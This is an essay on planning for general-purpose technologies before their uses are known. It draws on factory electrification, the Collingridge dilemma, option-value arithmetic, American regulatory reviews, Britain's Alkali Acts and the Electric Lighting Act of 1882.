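# How governments and firms planned for general-purpose technologies before their uses were known

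## Why uses are hard to foresee, and three ways of planning for them

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions possible in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks artificial intelligence (AI) is probably one too, because it has uses in many fields and is also a new way of coming up with ideas. Governments and firms have often had to make large decisions about such technologies before the main uses existed. Britain's Parliament passed its first Electric Lighting Act in 1882, probably a year before a factory first ran machinery on electricity. Legislators debating in 2026 whether to regulate AI now or wait are in a similar position.

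The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard definition in 1995. The technology has to be pervasive and have plenty of room for technical improvement, and advances in it have to make research more productive in the industries that adopt it. They called this last property innovational complementarity. Makers of electronic goods, for instance, build their own inventions around each new generation of chip. So many of the technology's eventual uses come from other people, in industries its inventor may know nothing about.

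Scholars disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Some recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw a handful in every period. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, looked at a list that ran from the waterwheel to the laser and worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand". The historian Alexander Field doubted that general-purpose technologies are a distinct class, since the cotton gin had enormous effects with only one purpose and the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but trivial effects. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer that the pen doesn't qualify because it has close substitutes. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, as it is between monopoly and competition, but still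 think the category is useful.

One of the six characteristics they list is that a general-purpose technology starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses. This is awkward for planners because nobody can name the moment when it becomes general. The electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 but clearly was in 1990. Planners can also expect too much of a technology. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential to become general-purpose, but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread.

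### The dynamo in the factory

Lighting was the first large market for dynamos, the machines that turn motion into electric current. In a 1990 article on computers and productivity, the economic historian Paul David made dynamos the standard example of slow diffusion. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises that article. David dated the incandescent lamp to 1879 and Thomas Edison's central stations in New York and London to 1881. By the turn of the century, only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery.

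Motors were at first a way to sell more current. Lamps burned at night, so the Edison company could serve daytime customers at little extra cost. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and by late 1886, 250 were running in American cities. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers used such motors over the next four decades.

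In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Owners of early electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

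The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. When a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids in 1893, two manufacturers offered to carry power from the river by wire and turn the usual long shafts with large motors. A General Electric salesman, S. B. Paine, proposed seventeen smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving one group of machines. This would also reduce dirt and the risk of fire. The owners accepted his bid, which was the most expensive.

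Unit drive put a motor on each machine. Most engineers of the 1890s reasonably advised against it for all but the largest tools. Machines in a group seldom all need full power at once, so separate motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Energy savings could not make much difference to a firm's accounts either, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. The large gain came from removing the shafts, which let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, gathered manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

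Even the people selling motors had missed this. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that its salesmen had promised savings of 20 to 60 per cent on coal bills, and that customers then found other savings nobody had promised.

Crocker's figures were estimates by enthusiasts at engineering meetings, but national statistics later moved in the same direction. According to Devine, the electric share of the power driving American factory machinery rose from under 5 per cent in 1899 to 25 per cent in 1909. David and Wright put it at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Over the next decade it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster, and productivity growth increased in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David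 and Wright also attribute part of this increase to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before, which gave employers a new reason to reorganise work.

Electrification took forty years mostly because the old mills still worked, and replacing a serviceable building did not pay. Electricity was also expensive until regional utilities, which had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, built large power stations and connected them. Real prices fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that any new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property and regulation, and that putting all of these in place usually takes decades.

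Some engineers foresaw how factories would use electricity. H. C. Spaulding was urging group drive in 1891, and by 1895 a few engineers held what a contemporary called "the extreme view" that every tool should have its own motor. They were right, but a mill owner in 1895 had no good way to tell their forecast from other confident ones, and group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

### Why inventors misjudge their own inventions

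Nathan Rosenberg, an economist of technological change at Stanford University, collected failures of this kind. He told a conference in June 1994 that the future was "obviously not obvious" to the contemporaries of most major twentieth-century inventions, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. *Perpetual Uncertainty*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives two of his reasons. New technologies start out primitive, so people judge them by what the first version can do. Their success may also depend on complementary inventions that do not exist yet. Bekar and colleagues add that inventors often have one specific use in mind, and that the wider uses of the computer and the internet came as a surprise.

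The telephone illustrates the problem of the primitive first version. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, in its account of Rosenberg's argument, says that the telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patent for $100,000. The company did so despite having more experience of sending messages by wire than almost anyone.

The laser's use in telephony depended on another invention, optical fibre to carry its light. Before that fibre was available, patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, were reportedly unwilling at first even to apply for a patent on the laser, because they thought it had no possible relevance to telephones. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at a time. The first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and those being laid in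 the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

Famous failed forecasts cannot show how often forecasters fail, because nobody has collected the successes as carefully. Bekar and colleagues think observers could tell early that nanotechnology and biotechnology might become general-purpose technologies. But predicting that a technology will be widely used is not enough for a ministry to know which industries will change, or for a firm to know which customers to build for.

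### The Collingridge dilemma and three responses

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty governments face in steering technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer when it is new, but nobody knows its effects yet. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to steer because people have invested money in it, learned skills for it and built other technologies around it. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and the later state, in which an early choice has become too hard to reverse, is called lock-in.

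Rules can become locked in, just as machines can. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the record of its conference in London, gives an example from Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators required extra metal in cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the extra metal is still compulsory. Morgan feared that regulators would also require extra metal in 3-D printed parts, which would remove much of the benefit of printing them.

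Collingridge's dilemma bites hardest where commitments harden faster than knowledge arrives. Planners have some influence over both speeds.

Adaptive regulation, also called planned adaptation, means writing rules with a plan for revising them as evidence comes in. A statute can require a review every five years, or include a sunset clause, under which it lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. The European Medicines Agency has tried approving drugs in stages, with new data at each stage. The drawback is uncertainty for firms, which want to know what the rules will be when their investments mature. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the London conference that established firms tend to prefer the rules under which they grew up, and that regulators fear looking arbitrary if they change their minds. Rules may also need revision when economic conditions change.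 In 2012 the United States set fuel-economy targets that ran to 2025, with a review due in 2017. By 2016, a fall in the price of oil had put the original cost-benefit case at risk.

An option is the ability, but not the obligation, to take a step later, when more evidence is available. Option-preserving investment is spending whose main benefit is keeping several future choices open. For example, a company might buy more land than its first plant needs, or build a machine in modules so that it can replace individual parts later.

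Institutional flexibility is the power, staff and information that let a body change its rules or take on new matters without legislators having to re-establish it. The other two approaches depend heavily on it. A review clause does little if the agency has nobody to carry out the review, and an option is worth nothing if its owner cannot tell when to use it.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Its average value is 110, so building now yields 10 on average. Now suppose the owner can wait until the value is known. The owner then builds only if the plant is worth 180, gaining 80, and otherwise loses nothing. Waiting therefore yields 40 on average. The extra 30 comes entirely from avoiding the bad plant, which would have lost 60 half the time.

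The owner may lose the chance to build while waiting, for example if a rival takes the site. If the probability of losing it is *p*, waiting yields 40(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 10 only when *p* is below 0.75.

For a regulator, the plant stands for a costly rule whose benefits are still uncertain, and *p* is the chance that the rule can no longer be imposed by the time its benefits are clear. The product may be in every home by then, or the firms that make it may have become strong enough to block any law. *p* expresses Collingridge's later stage as a probability. With these payoffs, a regulator could do better to wait even if the risk of lock-in were fairly high.

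That conclusion depends on the numbers. If the bad outcome rises from 40 to 90, building now yields 35 on average, and waiting is better only when *p* is below 0.125. If the delay itself harms the public by 10 in the original example, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Two officials can agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether to wait because they disagree about *p*, which is usually a guess.

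The example also leaves out the cost of gathering evidence, which often does not turn up by itself. Nobody could have learned what unit drive did for a factory by watching a steam engine. If the value of the plant becomes clear only through a trial that costs *c*, trying first yields 40(1 − *p*) − *c*. With *p* at 0.25, the trial beats building at once if it costs less than 20. Spending on the trial is a simple option-preserving investment. A government can also spend money to lower *p*, for instance by training inspectors early or writing a reserve power into the first statute, and each reduction of 0.1 adds 4 to the value of waiting.

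### A survey of American rules

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for cases in the United States where regulators planned to revise their rules, mainly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They counted a programme only if it included both a prior commitment to re-examine an existing policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for the purpose.

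Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules, but only Bush's 90-day exercise of 1992 left a public account of what the agencies did. A summary of reports from nearly 40 agencies yielded just eleven candidates. Administrative lawyers, agency staff and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide measures brought the total to 32.

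More than half failed the first test, which was whether the initiative had actually happened and had changed substantive rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Among the rest, some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others had gathered evidence but changed no rules. The road-safety agency published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but the staff interviewed did not know of any rule that had been changed as a result.

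The most developed of the five remaining programmes sets limits on common air pollutants. Congress required a review of each limit every five years, a detail added late to the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summarise the science, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a change. The agency has missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits against it led to court orders. Even so, the reviews changed what the agency measured. It first limited visible smoke and soot, moved to particles under 10 micrometres when studies tied smaller particles to illness, and later added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews.

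In air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board works without a timetable. It keeps teams ready to investigate any civil aviation accident and sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them.

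The remaining three are weaker. The Food and Drug Administration watches for adverse reactions after it approves a drug, but it long relied on busy doctors to suspect a drug they had prescribed and report it. Panels of the National Academies of Sciences revise the other two, which are nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals.

McCray and colleagues found that the cases shared two features. Someone outside the agency had imposed the arrangement, and the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also argue that expecting a review creates demand for research, since few funders will pay to study a question that is legally settled.

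Separation plausibly helps, because it lets a scientific panel report bad news about a rule without having to defend the rule. Outside pressure cannot be enough by itself. The presidential orders also came from outside the agencies, and most had little visible effect; the White House budget office had apparently dropped a similar mandate from Congress by 2004. The stronger survivors had either a statutory deadline that opponents could sue over or a standing body with its own investigators. Five cases are too few to settle this, and the survey did not check how many of the 27 rejected initiatives had the same features.

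Funding seems to matter as much as design. Panels once revised the human nutrition standards about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided core funding until 1995, and since then a review has had to wait until enough sponsors agree to pay for it. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors, two of them Canadian.

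## Britain's Alkali Acts, 1863–1906: a pollution law that followed the chemistry

The American review programmes that lasted had either a statutory deadline or a standing body of investigators. Britain's 1863 law on acid gas had both from the start. It would lapse in 1868 unless Parliament renewed it, and it gave a handful of inspectors the right to enter factories at any hour. Parliament and ministers later extended the scheme beyond one gas in one trade to cover cement works, tar works and eventually power stations. But the original rule also made a second kind of pollution worse, and for years neither the inspectors nor the local council could stop it.

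### Soda and its acid gas

Soda, or sodium carbonate, was the main product of what Victorians called the alkali trade. Makers of soap, glass and paper all needed it. British works used a process that Nicolas Leblanc had invented in 1791. Its first step was to heat common salt with sulphuric acid:

2NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2HCl

The hydrogen chloride, which the trade called muriatic acid gas, went up the chimney. Workers heated the sodium sulphate with coal and limestone in the next furnace, then washed out the soda with water. This left a sludge of calcium sulphide, the "alkali waste", which held almost all the sulphur that had gone in as acid. Every ton of soda left between 1.5 and 2 tons of waste, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*.

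By the 1850s British works were releasing about 115,000 tons of acid gas a year, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. Around St Helens in Lancashire, the gas killed trees and crops. A farmer who wanted compensation had to prove which works had done the damage. In a Commons debate in June 1863, recorded in Hansard, H. A. Bruce said for the government that this had been possible while the works stood apart, but that owners had since built more of them in the same districts, with taller chimneys that spread the smoke over a wider area.

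A remedy had existed since 1836, when William Gossage, an alkali maker in Worcestershire, invented a tower that condensed almost all of the hydrogen chloride, which dissolves readily in water. The leading firms condensed their gas, but others did not because it was expensive and, Bruce said, only a third of the acid could be sold at a profit.

### The bargain of 1863

Lord Derby, who owned land near St Helens, obtained a House of Lords inquiry in 1862. According to *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995), he and several manufacturers had already drafted a set of controls before the inquiry met. The most important would require works to condense 95 per cent of their hydrogen chloride gas.

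The manufacturers had reasons to cooperate. In January 1863 a county court awarded a farmer £11 for crops that copper fumes had ruined. The judge held that a victim could sue any one firm for the full sum, even if fifty had fouled the air. Every chemical works in the district faced that risk while the alkali bill was before Parliament, though the Court of Appeal eventually rejected the judge's view. The alkali makers accepted inspection on condition that they got a law separate from any rules for other trades.

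Lord Stanley of Alderley, who introduced the bill, told the Lords that it would require condensation "without determining in the Bill what the particular process should be", according to Hansard. The Commons also removed a draft requirement that each owner register the names of the articles the works produced. The MP John Bright had objected that a manufacturer would risk a penalty for every small new product. By contrast, Parliament wrote the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 around a single use, lamps.

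The bill was also narrow in scope, covering only alkali works and only one gas. Derby wanted to include sulphuric acid works. Bruce answered that alkali works had "an undoubted remedy" and that nobody could say this of other trades with the same certainty.

Derby also doubted that anyone could enforce it. He thought owners would learn when the inspector had left the district and let the gas out then. The draft penalties were £50 for a first offence but only £20, or £2 a day, for later ones, and he expected many manufacturers to pay the £2 rather than buy machinery.

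The sunset clause seems to have begun as a sceptic's compromise. Edward Bouverie, the member for Kilmarnock, called the bill "an entire novelty in legislation" and objected that it singled out one trade when others did more harm. Rather than oppose it outright, he said he would propose limiting it to a few years so that Parliament could reconsider the question. According to Hansard, the Act took effect on 1 January 1864 to allow time to build the condensing apparatus. It was to expire on 1 July 1868.

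### What the inspectors learned

The Board of Trade appointed Robert Angus Smith, a Manchester chemist, as inspector and left him to work out how to measure compliance. After an argument with the Treasury, the Board gave him four sub-inspectors, one for each region. Smith had seen chemists distort evidence when companies hired them as expert witnesses, and he insisted on chemical analysis that would stand up in court.

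Derby's worry soon came true, because five men could visit each works only occasionally and owners could release gas between visits. Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, developed what he called a self-acting aspirator, which drew air from the flue over several days. The inspectors installed these permanently and sealed them so that nobody at the works could tamper with them.

Inspectors also found that many works missed the limit because few employed a qualified chemist and most proprietors ran their processes by recipe. Smith's inspectors ended up advising on how to run the plant, and the Environmental Chemistry Group calls them "peripatetic consultants". This was risky because an inspector who passed a good idea from one firm to its rival could be accused of favouritism. Smith's annual reports to Parliament posed a similar problem because they contained a great deal of technical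 information, so he listed each works under a registration number instead of a name.

When the Act came up for renewal in June 1868, the minister Stephen Cave could therefore give figures for the escaping gas. According to Hansard, some works had lost as much as half their gas before 1863, and some manufacturers had doubted that anyone could get the loss below 10 per cent. The average loss in 1867 was 0.88 per cent. Cave gave most of the credit to the inspector's suggestions.

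The inspectorate took these measurements itself, and a works could still release more gas between samples. But the error would have to be very large for a real loss of more than 5 per cent to be measured as 0.88 per cent. Parliament made the Act permanent without altering it, asking only that Smith also report on other gases, some of which were said to be more dangerous.

Ministers had to bring evidence because the Act was due to expire, but the Commons second reading was very short. One member complained that the public was paying for inspection. No one asked whether a percentage was the right kind of limit, and that question was not taken up for another six years.

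### The repairs of 1874

By 1874 there were 130 or 140 alkali works, and crops were dying again. Hansard records that Lord Walsingham gave two reasons when he introduced an amending bill in the Lords. A percentage limit applies to each works separately, so total pollution grows with the industry. Twenty works that each lose 1 per cent of their gas do as much harm as four of the same size that each lose 5 per cent. A works could also meet the limit on average over a day while releasing enough gas in one hour to strip the leaves from an orchard overnight. Lord Ravensworth called the 1863 Act "practically a dead letter", and another peer also complained that it was ineffective.

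The new test limited the concentration of acid in the air leaving the works to one-fifth of a grain per cubic foot, or about 0.46 grams per cubic metre. An inspector could check this from a flue sample, without estimating how much gas the whole process had produced. But an owner could meet the limit by drawing more air up the chimney to dilute the acid. The 1906 Act required works to meet both the old test and the new one.

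The amending bill also covered gases for which there was no equivalent of the Gossage tower. Its fifth clause required owners to use "the best practicable means" to prevent the discharge of all other noxious gases. Owners therefore had to use the best control method workable at the time, and the requirement could become stricter as equipment improved, without a new Act. Smith and Fletcher argued that waiting for a complete technical solution was a mistake, because firms that had to keep trying were more likely to find one.

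For alkali works, this duty dates from 1874. Walsingham described the clause in June of that year, and Hawes also finds the duty in the 1874 Act. The Environmental Chemistry Group dates it to the 1881 Act, after a royal commission on noxious vapours had discussed the principle. The 1881 Act repealed the earlier Acts and combined their provisions, which probably explains the later date.

The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* contains the fullest version of the "best practicable means" rule. "Means" there covers the equipment, how workers use it and how well the owner supervises them, so buying a good condenser and neglecting it was an offence. Because the phrase was vague, an inspector had to tell the owner in writing, at least 21 days before a court hearing, which means the works had failed to use and which ones would be enough in the chief inspector's opinion. The court then decided.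 If the acid in the chimney gas was already below the fixed limit, the inspector could not object to it, which gave firms some certainty.

### More gases, more works

According to a summary on the website Sanitarc, the 1881 Act set standards for sulphur and nitrogen emissions and extended control to waste. By 1888 the inspectors covered more than a thousand chemical works, according to a contemporary article that HackerNoon has republished.

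The 1906 Act listed thirteen kinds of gas and fume and 21 classes of works besides alkali works. Parliament drew some of the classes broadly. One covered sulphuric acid made in lead chambers, the established method, and the next covered acid made by "any process other than the lead chamber process". A manufacturer who adopted a new method therefore stayed under inspection.

The Act also required a new works to have whatever equipment the chief inspector thought necessary before it could register. The owner therefore had to act on the inspector's judgement before production began, when doing so was cheapest. The over-heat pan, an older technique for concentrating sulphuric acid, got a looser limit of two grains of acid per cubic foot instead of one and a half, but only for three years.

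The 1881 Act seems to have given ministers less power to add to the lists than the Environmental Chemistry Group suggests. The Group says a minister could do so by order, but Parliament had to pass a special Act in 1884 to confirm an order on salt works. Under the 1906 Act, orders of this kind applied only to cement and smelting works, and again had no force until Parliament confirmed them. An inspector first had to look into whether the owners could control the fumes "at a reasonable expense".

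The Public Health (Smoke Abatement) Act of 1926 created a general power to extend the lists, and the Minister of Health proposed to use it the next year, according to a notice in The Gazette (1927). An order of 1958 added metal smelting, gas works and electricity generation, according to a borough report in the Wellcome Library. Ministers faced some checks on this power. Barnett Stross, an MP for Stoke-on-Trent, forced a debate on the next extension by moving to annul it, as Hansard (1962) records, and the minister held a public inquiry before making *The Alkali, &c. Works Order 1966*.

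Extending the list was easier than hiring staff. In 1955 the whole inspectorate was nine people, with salaries totalling about £14,830 a year, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1955). The Environmental Chemistry Group says that in 1956 the inspectorate supervised 1,794 processes in 92 works in England and Wales, and 116 processes in 82 works in Scotland. Its account of that period is based on that of W. A. Damon, chief inspector until 1955.

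The figure of 92 works in England and Wales cannot be right, probably because a digit is missing. That figure would mean almost twenty processes per works, against fewer than two in Scotland. England alone had 866 registered works in 1888, Kent and Essex had 121 between them in 1962 (Hansard, 1962), and the register held 1,832 by 1971 (Hansard, 1971). The number of processes is more believable, at about 200 for each member of staff. After ministers widened the list, they raised the staff in England and Wales from 10 in 1956 to 25 in 1961 (Hansard, 1961).

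The basic rules lasted a long time. The revised text of the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* still contains the 95 per cent rule, the concentration limit in metric units and the duty to use the best practicable means, along with provisions that phase them out as works move to permits under the Environmental Protection Act 1990.

### The smell at St Helens

If only a third of the condensed acid could be sold profitably, manufacturers had to put the rest somewhere. No speaker in the Lords debate of 16 April 1863 or the Commons debate of 19 June asked where. At St Helens, Hawes found, they poured much of it into the Sankey Brook and its tributaries. Thousands of tons of alkali waste lay in heaps along the same streams and leaked a yellowish liquid into them. Acid and waste reacted:

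CaS + 2HCl → CaCl₂ + H₂S

The product, hydrogen sulphide, is poisonous and smells of rotten eggs. People could smell it up to eight miles from the stream, and some said it kept them awake in hot weather. Manufacturers had dumped acid before the Act, but compulsory condensation left them with more of it to dump.

A local Act of 1869 gave the town council two years to clean the brook, but the deadline passed with no improvement. Robert McNicoll, the town's first medical officer, reported in 1873 that sickness was more common where the smell was worst, especially among infants. The council asked firms to stop dumping acid, but only once they had found an arrangement that suited them, so the firms kept dumping it. Alkali makers were influential. An alkali maker was mayor in each of the borough's first five years, and about a sixth of the population depended on the trade.

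In 1876 the council asked firms to adopt a new method of treating the drainage from the heaps, but they ignored the request. Under pressure from the royal commission, they agreed in January 1877 to stop draining acid into the brook. David Gamble, the leading local manufacturer, explained that the firms were making more bleaching powder, which used up the acid. Then the price of bleaching powder fell, and three of the oldest firms went bankrupt in the winter of 1878–79. By 1880 the town's tests showed that dumping had gradually returned to its former level.

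From 1881 a stronger law made it an offence to let acid and alkali waste mix. But the heaps covered more than 50 hectares, some were decades old, and inspectors could seldom prove whose drainage had met whose acid. The same problem of proof had defeated farmers before 1863. In October 1882 Smith urged the firms to join together to extract the sulphur, and when they gave no acceptable answer he wrote, "I feel unwilling to have the responsibility of longer delay." He died in 1884, before he could follow this up.

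A resident inspector, whom the council had lobbied for and Smith had opposed, was more successful at controlling the acid. By 1885 McNicoll reported that the only escapes were accidental. The solid waste took longer to deal with. Alexander Chance had developed a practical way to recover its sulphur by the late 1880s, but in 1890 only two St Helens firms were using it. That year the new United Alkali Company, a merger that included all the town's heavy chemical firms, promised to treat new waste within six months. Nobody touched the old heaps until the twentieth century.

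Much of the improvement came from the industry's decline. The Solvay process, a rival way of making soda, was driving Leblanc works out of business, and by the mid-1890s a third of those in St Helens had closed. Hawes studied only one town, and he leaves open whether other districts had the same trouble. In the north-east of England, for instance, firms could dump their waste at sea. His evidence still seriously weakens the usual view that the Alkali Acts succeeded, because that view rests largely on the inspectors' own reports.

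### Were the inspectors captured?

There is a reasonable case that the alkali inspectors were captured, meaning that they came to serve the industry they were supposed to control. The trade helped choose the 95 per cent limit. Inspectors gave firms technical advice and avoided the courts, and when officials asked Smith in the 1870s how many prosecutions he had brought, he said four. The Environmental Chemistry Group reports that his civil service colleagues were appalled. After 1878 his superiors told him to use the courts, but he remained reluctant.

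Garwood (2004) argues in *Green Crusaders or Captives of Industry?* that the state had made Smith and Fletcher arbitrators between industry and the environment, which strained their ideal of scientific neutrality. They had wide discretion, and their own values shaped how they used it. On her account, leniency could be a deliberate choice about how to get results, but it was never the neutral application of science that the inspectors claimed.

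The low number of prosecutions could reflect either a captured inspectorate or an obedient industry. The measured fall in acid gas suggests that firms did obey the law on those emissions. Compliance was also cheapest there, because the technology existed and firms could sell some of the acid. Sulphur recovery was expensive and unreliable, and the inspectors achieved little on it for years.

In Smith's case this looks more like weakness than sympathy. He began his prosecutions under the Act with two St Helens firms. He publicly disputed the manufacturers' claim that chemical fumes kept people healthy, and he distrusted their 1877 promise. The Local Government Board, by then his own department, disregarded his advice at crucial points. He fought its plan to hand enforcement to local authorities, which in St Helens would have meant a council where alkali makers had chaired the main committees.

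The 1906 Act barred anyone with a financial interest in a chemical works, or in a patent for pollution equipment, from serving as an inspector. That rule guarded against bribery, but not against an inspector gradually adopting a firm's view of its own difficulties. Fletcher is harder to defend on this count. He pressed the St Helens firms to treat their waste but sympathised with their reasons for delay. He did not suggest until 1890, six years after he became chief inspector, that they had had long enough and that treatment should be compulsory.

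## Britain's Electric Lighting Acts, 1882–1888: a law written for lamps

When Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882, public electricity supply barely existed, unlike the alkali trade, which was already decades old when Parliament first regulated it. Members therefore reasoned from gas and water, where Parliament had let private companies lay pipes under the streets on terms that later looked far too generous. Lord Salisbury, then prime minister, told the Lords in March 1888 that the gas companies had charged enormous prices because the competition Parliament had counted on did not exist. According to Hansard, he also doubted that the public would ever get free of its promises to the London water companies.

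Members of Parliament did not want a third monopoly of this kind, so the 1882 Act let a town council take over an electricity company after 21 years for the value of its used plant. By early 1888 the Board of Trade, the ministry that administered the Act, had granted powers to supply electricity 81 times but knew of no one who had used them. Parliament then extended the term to 42 years. Historians still disagree about how much of the delay the Act caused.

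### The terms of 1882

Parliament had begun with small trials. In 1879 a Commons committee advised against a general law but wanted councils to experiment. Gordon's *The State and Electrical Distribution* describes the seven local Acts that followed, most of which let a council borrow about £5,000 for electric lighting over five years. Gordon worked in the electricity business and wrote the paper around 1890 for a collection of essays against socialism. His account is hostile, but he sets out the clauses carefully.

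By 1882 inventors had shown practical lamps for indoor use, and electric companies, gas companies and councils all brought private bills to Parliament. The government responded with one general bill. Under the final Act, a supplier could obtain a licence from the Board of Trade for up to seven years, but only if the local council agreed. For a longer term it needed a provisional order, which the Board granted and Parliament confirmed. The council could oppose an order but had no veto. Both routes were meant to be cheaper than a private Act, which Lord Sudeley, who introduced the bill in the Lords, said could cost a company £10,000 or £20,000, according to Hansard.

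The quarrel was over section 27, which allowed a council to require a company to sell the part of its system within the council's district after 21 years, and every seven years after that. The council would pay the market value of the land, buildings and plant in their condition at the time, but nothing for the company's profits or for goodwill, which is the value of an established business beyond its equipment.

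The purchase terms were modelled on the UK Parliament's *Tramways Act 1870*, which also let councils buy out a company after 21 years and at seven-year intervals after that. But Gordon points out that a council that bought a tramway could not run the cars for profit, so the old company had a good chance of leasing the line back. An electricity company that was bought out would lose its business.

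In effect, each council received a free option to buy, so it could take over a successful company and leave a failing one alone. Salisbury, who was in opposition in 1882, objected that the companies would carry all the risk and the public would collect all the profit. The Earl of Camperdown answered that nobody could confiscate property that did not exist yet. He also correctly predicted that companies that disliked the terms would not go ahead.

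### Fifteen years or twenty-one

The government's first draft gave companies a secure term of seven years. A Commons committee raised this to 15 and the Lords to 21, and on 14 August 1882 the Commons had to decide whether to accept the Lords' figure. Sir John Jenkins feared another gas monopoly. Lewis Dillwyn, the member for Swansea, thought even 15 years was far too long because the whole science of electric lighting was younger than that. He feared that a company with such a term would "crystallize the invention" in its present state.

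Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, had supported a 15-year term but changed his mind within weeks. According to Hansard, he explained that the committee had expected trials on one street or in a few houses, for which 15 years was enough, but companies now seemed likely to build installations costing hundreds of thousands of pounds. He made 21 years the maximum, so a council and a company could still agree on a shorter term.

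Neither side had figures to support its case. According to Hansard, John Slagg told the Commons in July that the scientific witnesses had not given the committee even the cost of electric light, and that members "could only guess" at fair terms. Any useful accounts from the local experiments authorised in 1879 had apparently not reached the committee. Slagg took the lack of data as a reason not to tie councils to generous terms. It could as reasonably have been a reason to fix no purchase price at all, and Earl Cairns did ask the Lords to postpone the clause until the next session.

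The companies' opinions were not much help either. The Lord Chancellor assured the Lords that all the companies were satisfied with 15 years and that one was ready to make 95 applications, but Sir John Lubbock told the Commons that the chairmen of two leading companies had protested. In a boom, firms that hoped to sell patents and shares quickly had little reason to worry about what would happen in 1903.

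Lord Sudeley promised that if the terms failed to encourage supply, Parliament would have to change them. But the Act did not require anyone to check whether the terms were working. It had no review date and, unlike the alkali law of 1863, no expiry date.

### Gas as the measure of everything

The 1882 Act was officially for "lighting and other purposes", and the 1879 committee had mentioned power as well as light. In debate, though, members talked almost entirely about lamps. The bill defined "public purposes" as the lighting of streets, churches, theatres and similar places, and one member wanted to add music halls. The bill also protected customers' right to choose any form of lamp.

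Four years later the Lords still saw electricity as a source of light. Lord Rayleigh, a leading physicist, moved a reform bill in 1886 with a short history of electric lighting, from Humphry Davy's arc light to the lamps of Edison and Joseph Swan. According to Hansard, he wanted to put gas and electricity companies on the same footing. They would have to supply light to anyone within 25 yards of their mains, and could raise their dividends only if they lowered their prices. He mentioned mills and ships only as places that electricity had lit, at a time when factories had not yet moved from electric lamps to electric motors.

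Because a gasworks served one town, people who thought of electricity as a cleaner kind of gas saw the council as its natural owner. They also saw little harm in section 27, even though it allowed each council to buy the part of a larger system that lay in its own area. According to Hansard, the Earl of Crawford said in 1887 that he expected companies to put their machinery well outside London, where land was cheap, and run wires across the whole city. He could not see how compulsory purchase would work in that case. Another peer said in 1888 that an electrician who would have hesitated in 1882 to supply a house a mile away would now supply one 30 miles off. His figure was optimistic, but the distance over which electricity could be supplied was increasing.

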